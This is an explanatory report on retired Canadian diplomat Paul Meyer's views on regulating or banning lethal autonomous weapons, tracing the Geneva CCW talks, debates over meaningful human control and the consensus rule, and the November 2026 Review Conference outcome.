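# Paul Meyer on regulating or banning lethal autonomous weapons

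## Who Paul Meyer is and what the debate is about

Paul Meyer is a retired Canadian diplomat who writes about how states might agree to restrain new military technologies. These include lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed LAWS in Geneva for more than a decade. Some governments and campaign groups want a treaty that bans or limits them, but other governments see military value in them and do not want one. Meyer has long experience of disarmament talks, but he had no part in the talks on LAWS, and only a small share of his writing is about them.

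### A career in disarmament diplomacy

Meyer spent 35 years in the Canadian Foreign Service. The University of Ottawa's Centre for International Policy Studies, which publishes some of his commentary, lists postings in Oslo, Moscow, Brussels (at NATO), Washington and Tokyo, and then in Geneva from 2003 to 2007. There he was Canada's ambassador to the United Nations and to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for negotiating multilateral arms control treaties. At headquarters in Ottawa he was director general for international security from 1998 to 2001 and for security and intelligence from 2007 to 2010. The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2004) records him as the foreign affairs committee's witness on disarmament policy that December, six years after an earlier appearance.

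Those four years in Geneva gave Meyer a close view of the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus and seldom agrees on anything. Cesar Jaramillo, a Canadian disarmament advocate, told a 2024 Ottawa conference that it had produced virtually nothing in decades, according to the Centre for International Policy Studies' *Security Options for a Troubled World* (2024). Meyer is an experienced disarmament diplomat but an outside observer on LAWS. He left Geneva before autonomous weapons reached the diplomatic agenda there. Informal expert meetings on them began in 2014 and the formal expert group followed two years later, but nothing in his biography indicates that he took part in either.

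Meyer has taught a course on diplomacy at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia since 2011. He is a director of the Canadian Pugwash Group, which he chaired from 2017 to 2021. The group is the national branch of a scientists' movement that grew out of opposition to nuclear weapons. He is also a senior adviser to ICT4Peace, a foundation concerned with digital technology and conflict, and a senior fellow at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

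These affiliations are limited evidence of Meyer's own views on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR works on military AI, and Lederer (2026), in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, reported in October that the institute was about to launch an international forum on it. Meyer's fellowship, however, is in the programmes on weapons of mass destruction and space security. His institute profile, UNIDIR's *Paul Meyer*, lists his subjects as Canadian diplomacy, nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament, outer space security and cyber security, and does not mention AI. ICT4Peace has a collection of papers and lectures on autonomous weapons and related topics going back to 2018, but these are poor evidence of what Meyer, as one adviser, thinks. Canadian Pugwash helped to host the 2024 conference in Ottawa, where the speakers on the autonomous weapons panel were Branka Marijan and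 Alexandra Volokhova, not Meyer.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

States have never agreed on a definition of LAWS. Mathis (2026), in *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’*, defines them simply as weapons that "choose their own targets", which is adequate for most purposes.

A remotely piloted drone and a lethal autonomous weapon could have the same airframe and explosive. The difference is whether a person chooses the specific target. With a small remotely piloted drone, a pilot some kilometres back from the front line watches the video feed, picks out an enemy armoured vehicle and steers the drone into it. With an autonomous one, the operator sets only a search area and a type of target before launch. Software on board checks the camera image against its model of an armoured vehicle, finds a match and sends the drone into a dive. Nobody has confirmed that vehicle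 as a target, and people may not know which one it was until afterwards.

Real systems are close to this description. Volokhova told the Ottawa conference about drones that can follow and fire on vehicles and people, and said that several such systems had already appeared in Ukraine. She also described unmanned ground vehicles, four-legged robots for rough terrain, and submarines. She noted that developers are especially keen to add autonomy at sea.

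Enemark told a UK parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that a weapon with AI in it is usually not an autonomous weapon, because AI may perform one, some or all of the weapon's functions and people have to perform the rest. For example, a piloted drone that uses AI to steady the picture is still a piloted drone. It is harder to classify a drone whose pilot selects a vehicle and then loses the radio link to jamming, leaving software to guide the drone through the last few hundred metres. A person selected the target but could no longer call off the attack. Reasonable delegations can disagree about whether that drone is an autonomous weapon, which is one reason a definition is hard to agree on.

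Decision-support systems are a separate category of programs that recommend targets or actions to a person who formally makes the decision. Marijan said that they had drawn much more attention since their use in Gaza. More recently, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the Maven Smart System helped US forces identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. The weapon itself can be an ordinary bomb dropped from an ordinary crewed aircraft, because the software is used earlier, when someone is drawing up the target list.

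Formally, then, a human made the decision, but it is less clear how much judgement that person exercised. Participants in the UN meeting that Arms Control Today covered warned that a faster pace of combat leaves less time for informed judgement. The experts in the Asser Institute's *Decision support systems and human machine interaction* discussed how reliance on such software can weaken human control even when a person is nominally in charge. The Geneva talks are about LAWS rather than decision support software, so a resulting treaty might not cover a system like Maven.

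### The treaty, the expert group and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and a state can accept some protocols without accepting all. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, and a rule on LAWS could be added as a new protocol.

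The working body is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name consists largely of government delegations. CCW members established it in 2016, and it has met every year since 2017, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. The group reports to the annual meeting of the treaty's members and cannot make law.

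Early on, the GGE settled some general principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in December 2019. International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, applies fully to LAWS, and human beings remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Agreement was much thinner on what to do next. Digital Watch records four options from the group's discussions:

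- a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, with prohibitions and regulations on LAWS
- a political declaration on principles such as human control and accountability, which would carry no legal obligation
- more discussion of how people and machines interact in weapons, and of how existing law applies
- no new legal measures, on the view that existing humanitarian law already covers the matter

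People who call for "regulation" can mean either of the first two, so it is worth checking which one a speaker has in mind.

The GGE may do only what its mandate from CCW members allows, so a group with a mandate to discuss cannot start negotiating a treaty. The 2023 mandate lay somewhere between discussion and negotiation. Under it, the group was to formulate a "set of elements of an instrument", and the mandate ran until November 2026, as Martin explains in *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*. The word "instrument" left open whether the result would be binding. The GGE's chair collected possible elements in successive drafts, which delegates call the rolling text.

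The Review Conference, a meeting about every five years at which CCW members review the whole treaty, makes the larger decisions about mandates. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with delegates from more than 120 states, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). In a video message, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The delegates could decide whether to launch negotiations on rules, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

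All of these bodies work by consensus. The chair presents a text, and it passes without a vote unless a delegation objects. A single objection blocks it, however many states support it. Consensus is less demanding than unanimity because a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. Still, each state has something close to a veto over the mandate, the GGE's reports and any final protocol. Much of the bargaining therefore happens before the chair presents a text, and the wording tends to move towards what the most reluctant delegation can accept.

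The group's last report under the 2023 mandate looks like an example. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) praised states for completing the work but complained that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, has an interest in saying that states made more progress than the report shows. Even so, it judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The obvious alternative for states that have lost patience is the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough.

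### What Meyer has written

Most of Meyer's recent work is about subjects other than autonomous weapons. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Recent publications by Canadian Pugwash members* lists twelve items by him between June 2025 and July 2026, two of them podcasts. Three of the articles concern nuclear weapons or the treaty against their spread, two concern cyber security and one concerns space. The others cover missile defence, the strikes on Iran, NATO and Canada's place in the world. The Centre for International Policy Studies lists seven of his posts from November 2023 to March 2026, which include some of the same pieces and cover a similar range of subjects. Neither list contains an article whose title mentions autonomous weapons. Both lists are short and recent, so an older piece could exist, but no article by Meyer devoted to LAWS has been found.

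One possible exception is the Centre for International Policy Studies' *Ensuring the Role of Humans in Military Applications of AI* (16 October 2026). Its title directly addresses the subject, and Meyer writes for the Centre. But his authorship is unconfirmed, so the article cannot count as evidence of his views.

Three articles Meyer wrote for Open Canada, a foreign policy magazine, are closer to the debate, but they are not about weapons that select targets. In one, he discusses the flurry of government action on AI and expects international cooperation on governing it to remain elusive. In another, he argues that UN member states need "new or re-tooled diplomatic vehicles" for disarmament as a whole. Both are probably earlier than his February 2025 article on the Paris AI summit, because they appear below it in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest.

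*The Paris AI Summit* is about civilian AI governance. In it, Meyer describes a meeting of more than 100 countries that ended with a statement which China signed and the United States and the United Kingdom did not. He attributes the American refusal to the Trump administration's hostility to regulation and suspects that the British refused more to please Washington than because of the text. Two UN initiatives, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, remind him of a "let's create a royal commission to study the problem" approach, though he grants that they keep a shaky consensus alive. He is also wary of treaties that a limited group draws up. He writes that the Council of Europe's AI treaty might bring firmer commitments but could also put off states that did not help draft it. Simon Fraser University's *The Paris AI Summit*, a notice of 14 February 2025, describes him as interested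 in "how the international system accommodates powerful new technologies", which fits nearly everything on these lists.

That leaves a conference talk as the main source for Meyer on LAWS. Meyer (2025) gave the talk, *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Weapons*, at a plenary session of the 63rd Pugwash Conference in Hiroshima on 5 November 2025. The session was about how newer technologies might make nuclear weapons more dangerous. As a former diplomat, Meyer chose to speak about the "software" of diplomatic processes, which he thought got far less coverage than military hardware. He discussed space, cyber and AI in turn. Much of the AI part is about UN initiatives on AI in general and human control over nuclear weapons. Only four sentences, well under a tenth of the talk, deal directly with autonomous weapons and the negotiations over them.

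All four are descriptive. Meyer tells the audience what the UN has discussed, who has sought a ban and who has resisted it, and what alternatives some frustrated states are now considering. He also says that the talks, which require consensus, have produced little beyond a general affirmation of human control. He gives more of his own opinion on space. He says "I believe" that the UN working group there could agree on substantial measures, and that a rule on satellites that approach other states' satellites would by itself be significant progress. He offers no comparable judgement on LAWS and does not say whether he favours a ban. Nor does he discuss Canada's position, which Martin calls one of studied ambiguity.

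## Human control and the case for binding rules

### Meyer's doubt about commanders

Near the end of his Hiroshima talk, Meyer discussed a November 2024 meeting at which, according to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Meyer granted that the value of such statements is debatable, especially since Biden has left office, but he thought this one had put the issue on the international agenda. He said he would welcome a similar joint statement from all five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Even with such pledges, though, commanders may be relying on AI decision support, and Meyer asked whether we can "assume meaningful agency on the part of such commanders".

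He ended the talk one sentence later without answering the question. But a government could fully keep such a promise even if nearly everything the person giving the order knew came from software.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls the case people usually have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a computerised warning of an American missile launch, judged correctly that it was false, and did not pass it on to his superiors. His presence helped only because he was willing to doubt the warning. An officer with more faith in the system could have satisfied the Biden–Xi pledge and still reported the launch. According to the Centre for International Policy Studies' *The Security Challenges of Emerging Technologies* (2023), Peggy Mason, a former Canadian ambassador for disarmament, warned of such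 faith at a 2023 Ottawa conference where Meyer also spoke, on space. She said that people in nuclear command can develop automation bias, over-relying on a system and unconsciously assuming it is right.

This part of the doubt also largely applies to conventional weapons. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* attributes the main risk of military AI in general to how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it. Meyer quoted a General Assembly resolution on military AI that mentions "human judgment and control over the use of force", and said this language was as relevant to nuclear weapons as to conventional ones.

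The pledge itself is harder to extend to conventional weapons. A decision to use nuclear weapons is extremely rare and belongs to a head of government, who has little obvious reason to hand it to a machine. Even so, the United States and Russia opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which a UN committee approved the day after Meyer spoke by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. With conventional weapons, militaries have a reason to remove the human operator. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, points out that a weapon with no operator doesn't need a constant communication link, so it can work where the signal is lost. Militaries would give up that advantage if they promised that a human would approve every strike. On military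 AI outside the nuclear decision, Biden and Xi called only for developing it in "a prudent and responsible manner".

Meyer's question is also about decision support rather than LAWS. Any control people have over LAWS must come from the limits they set before launch and from their ability to call the weapon off.

### An illustration: sixty targets in an hour

In an example with invented numbers, an officer has an hour to approve or reject 60 buildings and vehicles that software has picked out as targets, which gives her one minute for each. Crewed aircraft will carry out the strikes, so this is a case of decision support. To have meaningful control, she needs at least enough time and information to judge each target, and the power to refuse.

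She can reject any strike, and none goes ahead without her approval. But if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written reason, a minute may only be long enough to approve.

Lack of time is the plainest reason her control fails. Suppose a proper check of one target takes ten minutes, because she has to look at recent images, find out who uses the building and see what else is on the street. In an hour she can check six targets and has to take the other 54 on trust. If the software is wrong about one target in ten, the list contains six mistakes, and six random checks will catch 0.6 mistakes on average. If she approves all the unchecked targets, five or more wrong ones will usually go through. She could do better by checking the doubtful cases first, but only if the software reliably indicates which ones those are.

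The information condition mostly fails as well. Her screen shows a location, a category and perhaps a confidence score, all from the system she is supposed to be checking. If an error began with out-of-date data, the display will repeat it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, warns in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) that representative data for war are hard to obtain because conflicts are volatile and each side tries to deceive the other. It adds that the resulting systems can hamper the judgement they are meant to support. Adding staff would solve only the time problem. Ten officers with six targets each would have ten minutes per target, but if they all looked at the same screen, they would still have only the system's own output to check it against.

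Speakers at a panel of the NATO Association of Canada called this kind of approval "rubber stamping". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 feared targeting would outpace human checks. These warnings do not measure how often officers approve a target they would have rejected with more time.

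A minute is sometimes enough. If the 60 targets were bridges and ammunition depots that analysts had studied for weeks, the officer might only need to confirm that nothing had changed. The time needed depends on the target and on the work others have already done.

### "Context-appropriate" control

The drafters in Geneva have tried to allow for this. Meyer credited the CCW talks with a general affirmation of "meaningful human control", which was perhaps generous, because the rolling text of May 2025 used a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that wording, the kind and amount of control may vary with the situation. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles on the open sea might need less supervision than a drone over a town.

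The phrase is flexible, but its weakness is that someone, presumably the state using the weapon, has to decide what is appropriate. Mason objected to similar wording in a 2023 American declaration, which asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment". She noted that an appropriate level could be none at all, and she thought "meaningful human control" was much more rigorous. Canada has its own version, "appropriate human involvement", and Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons* called the meaning of "appropriate" there "anybody's guess". Meyer has not commented on the choice between these phrases.

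Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, responded to the Geneva chair in May 2025. It agreed that control need not be absolute. A kill switch gives meaningful control only if the operator has time to use it, and limits set in advance give less control the earlier they are set. Human Rights Watch wanted people to exercise control at the time of the attack, because that is when they must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. In the example of the well-studied bridge, the officer cannot learn from weeks of earlier analysis that a bus full of refugees is crossing at the time of the attack.

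Human Rights Watch would also reverse the reasoning, so that the level of control available determines whether a setting is suitable for the weapon. It cited the example of cluster munitions. Supporters used to say these weapons would be safe against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This is a strong argument against leaving the context to the user's discretion, but a weaker one against the phrase itself, since a treaty could specify which targets, areas and durations are acceptable.

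Even a well-drafted rule on LAWS might not cover the officer with 60 targets or the users of Maven. The EurAsian Times quotes the ICRC's delegate as urging states to go further and preserve human control and judgement in "all decisions that pose risks to the life and dignity" of people in armed conflict, which would include the officer's decisions.

### What a treaty would add to existing law

Under existing humanitarian law, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and must take precautions. Using a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is therefore already illegal where civilians are present. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons for legality.

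Canada started from this point in its 2024 submission to the UN. It accepted that a legally binding instrument was one option, but found it "unclear at this stage what gaps" it would fill, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. But Canada opposed fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would make responsibility hard to trace, and argued that a weapon without some human control would break existing humanitarian law. It wanted states to agree next on what human involvement the law requires.

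The challenge is fair, because anyone who wants a treaty should be able to name something it would forbid that present law does not. The ICRC's answer is "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", which its president and the UN Secretary-General described as a moral red line in a joint appeal in August 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Humanitarian law allows attacks on enemy soldiers, so a weapon that identified soldiers reliably, under a commander who had set its area and hours of operation, might pass a legal review today, but a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would outlaw it.

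Human Rights Watch identified another gap, since humanitarian law governs only armed conflict and police forces could use autonomous weapons too. It wants an instrument that applies in all circumstances.

Canada's submission points to a further gap, although Canada did not call it one. Each government reviews its own weapons, and Canada proposed only a voluntary exchange of information about the results. Two governments could therefore examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. Canada wrote that states still had to agree on the line between a fully autonomous weapon and one with appropriate human involvement. A treaty is one way to draw that line. It would bind only the states that joined, but it would give them a common test. Canada's list of principles would not provide one, because its main prohibition covers weapons that "cannot be used in compliance" with humanitarian law,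 which are already unlawful.

Canadian policy has moved back and forth. The government used to argue that existing law was sufficient. At the end of 2019, the foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, received a mandate to advance a ban on fully autonomous weapons, as Project Ploughshares' *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020) recounts. By the 2023 Ottawa conference, participants complained that the government had done nothing meaningful with the instruction and had dropped it from later mandate letters. In October 2025, Global Affairs Canada (2025) said it was encouraged by the Geneva talks and repeated that LAWS must comply with humanitarian law. Martin argues that Canada should now publicly support a binding treaty. Meyer has not addressed what gap a treaty would fill.

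### A full ban or two tiers

A treaty could ban all LAWS, or it could have two tiers, prohibiting some of these weapons and regulating the rest. A full ban, read literally, could cover the ship's gun as well as a drone that hunts people. Under a two-tier treaty, the drone would probably be prohibited, but the gun could stay in service under conditions, for example that it fires only at missiles, only in a defined area, and with a sailor able to switch it off.

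The two-tier approach has the wider support. The August appeal called for bans and restrictions, but not a blanket ban. Human Rights Watch, though associated with the word "ban", also wants an instrument that both prohibits and regulates. Canada welcomed the same combination, which it calls a two-track approach, but did not commit itself to a treaty. The main dispute among supporters is therefore about what belongs in the prohibited tier. Human Rights Watch objected that the May 2025 draft did not prohibit anti-personnel systems. The argument continued in December 2026, when the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, called for states to revisit the idea of such a prohibition.

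Meyer described others as seeking a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", but the term leaves unclear which kind of treaty they want. If it means weapons outside any human control, the ban would be the upper tier of a two-tier treaty, and even Canada says it opposes such weapons. If it means any weapon that picks its own targets, the ban would be much broader. Meyer does not say which he means, and he does not endorse a full ban, the two-tier approach or any other binding instrument.

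### Binding or voluntary rules

Meyer has said more about the legal form of agreements when discussing space. At the 2023 conference, he said that China, Russia and Indonesia favoured legally binding agreements, while the United States and its allies preferred political commitments on transparency and confidence-building. In the rapporteur's paraphrase, he thought there should be scope for both, including a binding instrument to reinforce the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Two years later in Hiroshima, he complained that "increasingly tiresome debates" over binding and non-binding measures had undermined the UN working group on space, when delegates could have been devising measures with tangible benefits.

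These remarks show that Meyer is open to treaties but does not want arguments over legal form to delay useful measures. He would probably accept a good voluntary rule on autonomous weapons while others kept pressing for a treaty, but this is an inference, since he has never applied the complaint about space to LAWS.

Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, does make that argument about LAWS. He thinks a "ban or bust" debate has hidden the range of options that governments are considering. A political declaration, or guidance on how existing law applies, could influence behaviour and prepare the ground for later law. He objects to treating a treaty as the only result that counts as success, not to a treaty itself. He adds that a more open debate might reveal more agreement than states expect, or less.

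The comparison with space has limits. Meyer favours a rule that would require prior notice and consent for satellite approaches. That requirement is clear, and other states can track satellites and see when one comes too close. For autonomous weapons, states still disagree about how much human control to require, and an outsider watching a strike cannot tell whether an officer considered the target for ten minutes or ten seconds. Compliance would therefore be hard to check under either a voluntary pledge or a treaty.

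Human Rights Watch (2025) continues to press for treaty negotiations. Blanchard acknowledges that some policymakers fear a modest agreement would prevent stronger regulation later. Meyer's account of cyber security gives this fear some support. In 2015 states agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace, which he regards as a major accomplishment and still a "helpful reference", although compliance has been "not stellar". Ten years later, he judged that states were "still a long way from codifying specific measures of restraint" on offensive cyber operations.

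## Why the Geneva talks have moved slowly

### Meyer's diagnosis

Meyer explained the slow pace in two sentences of the Hiroshima talk. He said that states "interested in exploiting the military usage of AI" had resisted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that in a forum that decides by consensus, little had happened beyond a general affirmation of human control. Under a consensus rule, a single reluctant state can block a decision. He did not name the resisting states or say whether their interests or the consensus rule mattered more.

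Seven months later, Meyer (2026) gave more weight to interests in *Requiem for a Treaty*, an article on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty's members had just failed to agree on a final document at a third consecutive review conference. He wrote that under consensus "the few can readily stymie the desires of the many", but he spent much of the article on how the five recognised nuclear powers had diluted or deleted other states' proposals over four drafts. He blamed the "selfishness of leading powers" for the lack of progress.

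### From informal meetings to a draft text

The first informal meeting on LAWS, in 2014, lasted four days. HuffPost reported afterwards that states had reached a consensus against "fully autonomous weapons". This is close to the affirmation of human control that Meyer credited to the talks eleven years later. States probably agreed on the broad principle so quickly because it required little of them. A government could oppose "fully autonomous" weapons and define the term to exclude anything it was building.

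The GGE first met in November 2017, chaired by Amandeep Singh Gill of India. Campaigners wanted a negotiating mandate by the end of 2018 and a finished protocol by the end of 2019 (Common Dreams, 2017), but they got neither. After a meeting in August 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) complained that consensus allowed "just a few or even a single state" to block what a majority wanted, and that this had effectively just happened.

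Government papers from this period are good evidence for Meyer's point about interests. Human Rights Watch (2019) cited a Russian paper on the "potential opportunities and limitations of military uses" of these weapons and an American one on the "humanitarian benefits" of the technology. The American paper also suggests that Meyer's word "exploiting" is a little too simple. It describes a government that resists a ban because it wants the weapon for its own advantage, but the same government can also sincerely believe that a more accurate weapon would spare civilians.

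In late 2019, CCW members endorsed the guiding principles on humanitarian law and human responsibility. They gave themselves two more years to develop a "normative" framework instead of starting treaty negotiations, according to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation republished. The principles mostly reaffirmed duties that states already had, so the reluctant governments gave up very little by accepting them.

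The two years ended at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. In August 2021, Acheson (2021) had written in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 3* that positions were converging, though a handful of countries were still committed to developing the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) told states they had to either approve negotiations on a protocol or leave the CCW to negotiate elsewhere. The conference did not approve negotiations, and Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, listed the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) concluded that the talks had failed to produce "even voluntary commitments", although the vast majority of CCW members agreed that a binding instrument was urgently needed.

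The 2023 mandate changed the work more than its cautious wording suggests, because it gave the chair a text to draft. The 12 May 2025 version of this rolling text covered definitions, prohibitions, human oversight, risk mitigation and accountability, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons*. Delegations could now argue about particular sentences, which is slow but closer to treaty-making than debating in general terms whether new rules are needed.

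Support for negotiating on that text then grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 states that were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". Three of the 42 were observers, so 39 CCW members backed the statement, under a third of the total. By March 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiations, which Martin notes is more than half the membership. France, Germany and Pakistan signed the September statement along with Austria and Mexico, so a government with a serious military does not necessarily oppose negotiations. Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, also backed the call, but told delegates that it was up to states whether to negotiate in the CCW or another body.

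The extra supporters made objecting more embarrassing and showed how many might be willing to move to another forum, though they added no formal power.

Meyer spoke in Hiroshima two months after the Brazilian statement and mentioned neither it nor the rolling text. He was right that there had been "little progress" in what states had formally adopted, but he understated how far the drafting had advanced. By then it had gone well beyond an affirmation of human control.

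### The November 2026 Review Conference

Before the Seventh Review Conference, supporters of controls called it the "last best chance" to agree on rules, according to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The 128 members of the CCW had to decide whether to launch negotiations, on what terms and for how long. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried.

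The United States proposed that any negotiations last five years, which would have taken them to roughly the next Review Conference. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted one year. France and some others tried to build support for a hybrid instrument, with both binding provisions and voluntary measures, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026).

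Russia opposed binding rules, though news reports are less clear about what it wanted instead. It slowed the week's talks by objecting to the rules of procedure, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. On the last night, negotiators spent hours on a handful of words. The talks were due to finish on Friday evening but ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

The members agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on LAWS over the next two years, according to the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that Thoeni told AFP some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate" instead. He expected the work to distinguish weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those it permits but states could still regulate, which is the two-tier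 approach in outline.

States have not yet decided whether the instrument will be legally binding. The GGE will continue drafting it until 2028 and will recommend whether it should have legal force, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Because the GGE also works by consensus, the states that refused to promise a binding instrument in November can block a recommendation for one in 2028.

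Each side gave something up. The United States accepted two years rather than five, and Russia let through a text it had obstructed for a week. Supporters of a treaty got a deadline and the word "instrument", but no commitment to negotiate and no promise of binding rules. Thoeni called the deal a significant achievement. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to binding law. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. The GGE's old mandate was expiring, and the group might have lost its authority to continue if the conference had failed.

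The conference mostly confirms Meyer's explanation. States that have the technology did not want binding limits on it, and because decisions require consensus, their refusal weakened the result. His description of the progress now looks dated, since all 128 members have agreed to draft an instrument, which is more than they would do in 2021, but they have still not adopted any new rules. Meyer appears not to have commented publicly on the outcome.

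### Interests or the voting rule?

Of the two causes, the voting rule explains most of why the CCW has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. If the CCW had been able to decide by a two-thirds majority in November, with nothing else changed, a mandate would very probably have passed. With all 128 members voting, 86 votes would have been enough, and about 100 countries already supported binding rules.

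The consensus rule would cause little delay if no major military power particularly wanted autonomous weapons. States banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, under this same treaty.

A majority vote could have led to negotiations and eventually a treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel could have declined to join it, leaving their weapons as unrestricted as before. A change in what those governments want would restrain the weapons. The voting rule therefore does more to explain why there is no negotiating mandate, but conflicting interests are the bigger obstacle to limiting the weapons, because they do more to explain why the states most able to build them have accepted no new limits.

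The history of the NPT supports this. Ebo and Prizeman, two UN disarmament officials, point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) that the rules of NPT review conferences allow a two-thirds vote once efforts to reach consensus have run out. The members have never used it to adopt a decision. Most of them think a decision without consensus would be politically weak, and the nuclear powers would be unlikely to carry out one they had rejected. Meyer's phrase about the few stymieing the many is accurate, but in the NPT the majority has chosen not to use its power to outvote them.

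Meyer has also criticised the First Committee, the part of the UN General Assembly that handles disarmament, which often votes on proposals. At its 2025 session, it put 49 of its 63 adopted proposals to a vote. In *Dithering over Disarmament*, Meyer complained that the committee had failed to advance plans for a special session on disarmament, even though it was able to vote.

Even in the CCW, the consensus rule depends partly on what governments want. Article 36, a British campaign group, calls consensus there "a kind of custom" rather than a formal rule. If that is correct, the majority keeps the custom going, presumably because it wants the military powers to stay.

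Besides blocking decisions, the consensus rule hides who objects. Ebo and Prizeman note that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, which makes opposition look more isolated than it is. Russia drew most of the attention for obstruction in November, but the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Other governments may have been glad to let them do the arguing, and a recorded vote would have shown how many others were opposed.

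### The case for consensus

The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the states that matter most in the talks. Ebo and Prizeman credit it with drawing a wide range of countries into the CCW, including the militarily significant ones, but add that it has made substantive progress difficult. Governments that doubt the need for any new rules have taken part in the GGE. When a provision survives in a draft that Russian and American delegates have argued over for years, that is some evidence of what their governments might tolerate. A text written only by states that already agree would provide much less.

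The GGE's output also deserves more credit than its critics give it. All CCW members accepted the 2019 principles, including the states that opposed a treaty. The consensus process produced the rolling text, which Martin considers the most developed multilateral framework for LAWS so far.

A state that stays in the talks can still reject the result. It can let a treaty text pass and then never join the treaty. It can also dissociate itself from an agreement it chose not to block, as Russia did with a set of voluntary guidelines on managing ammunition. Russia later said it did not intend to comply with them. If the talks on LAWS ended the same way, consensus would not have secured much from Russia.

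Ebo and Prizeman also give a reason to think that consensus is less necessary for LAWS than for nuclear weapons. Measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the agreement of the states that have them. They suggest that more flexible procedures could plausibly win broad endorsement for some rules of humanitarian law. A rule that weapons must not select people as targets would be closer to these humanitarian rules, and states could adopt it for their own forces without waiting for Russia. But the rule would put them at a greater disadvantage if their likely opponents refused to adopt it, so many of them still want the large powers included.

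A more modest reform would require consensus on the substance of an agreement but not on procedure. Ebo and Prizeman think this is worth considering where states use procedural disputes to prevent substantive talks from starting. It might have prevented some of the cancelled meetings at the November conference, but it would not have made Russia or the United States accept binding rules. Under the CCW's present practice, any one of its 128 members could probably block this reform too.

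## Where else rules could be negotiated

In Hiroshima, Meyer said that some states frustrated with the CCW were looking at new mechanisms under the UN General Assembly, which, unlike the CCW, decides by majority. He did not say whether he thought those states were right.

### One vote under two rules

On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 on LAWS by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the American Society of International Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*. Any one of those three could have blocked the text under a consensus rule, but in the Assembly the majority outvoted them.

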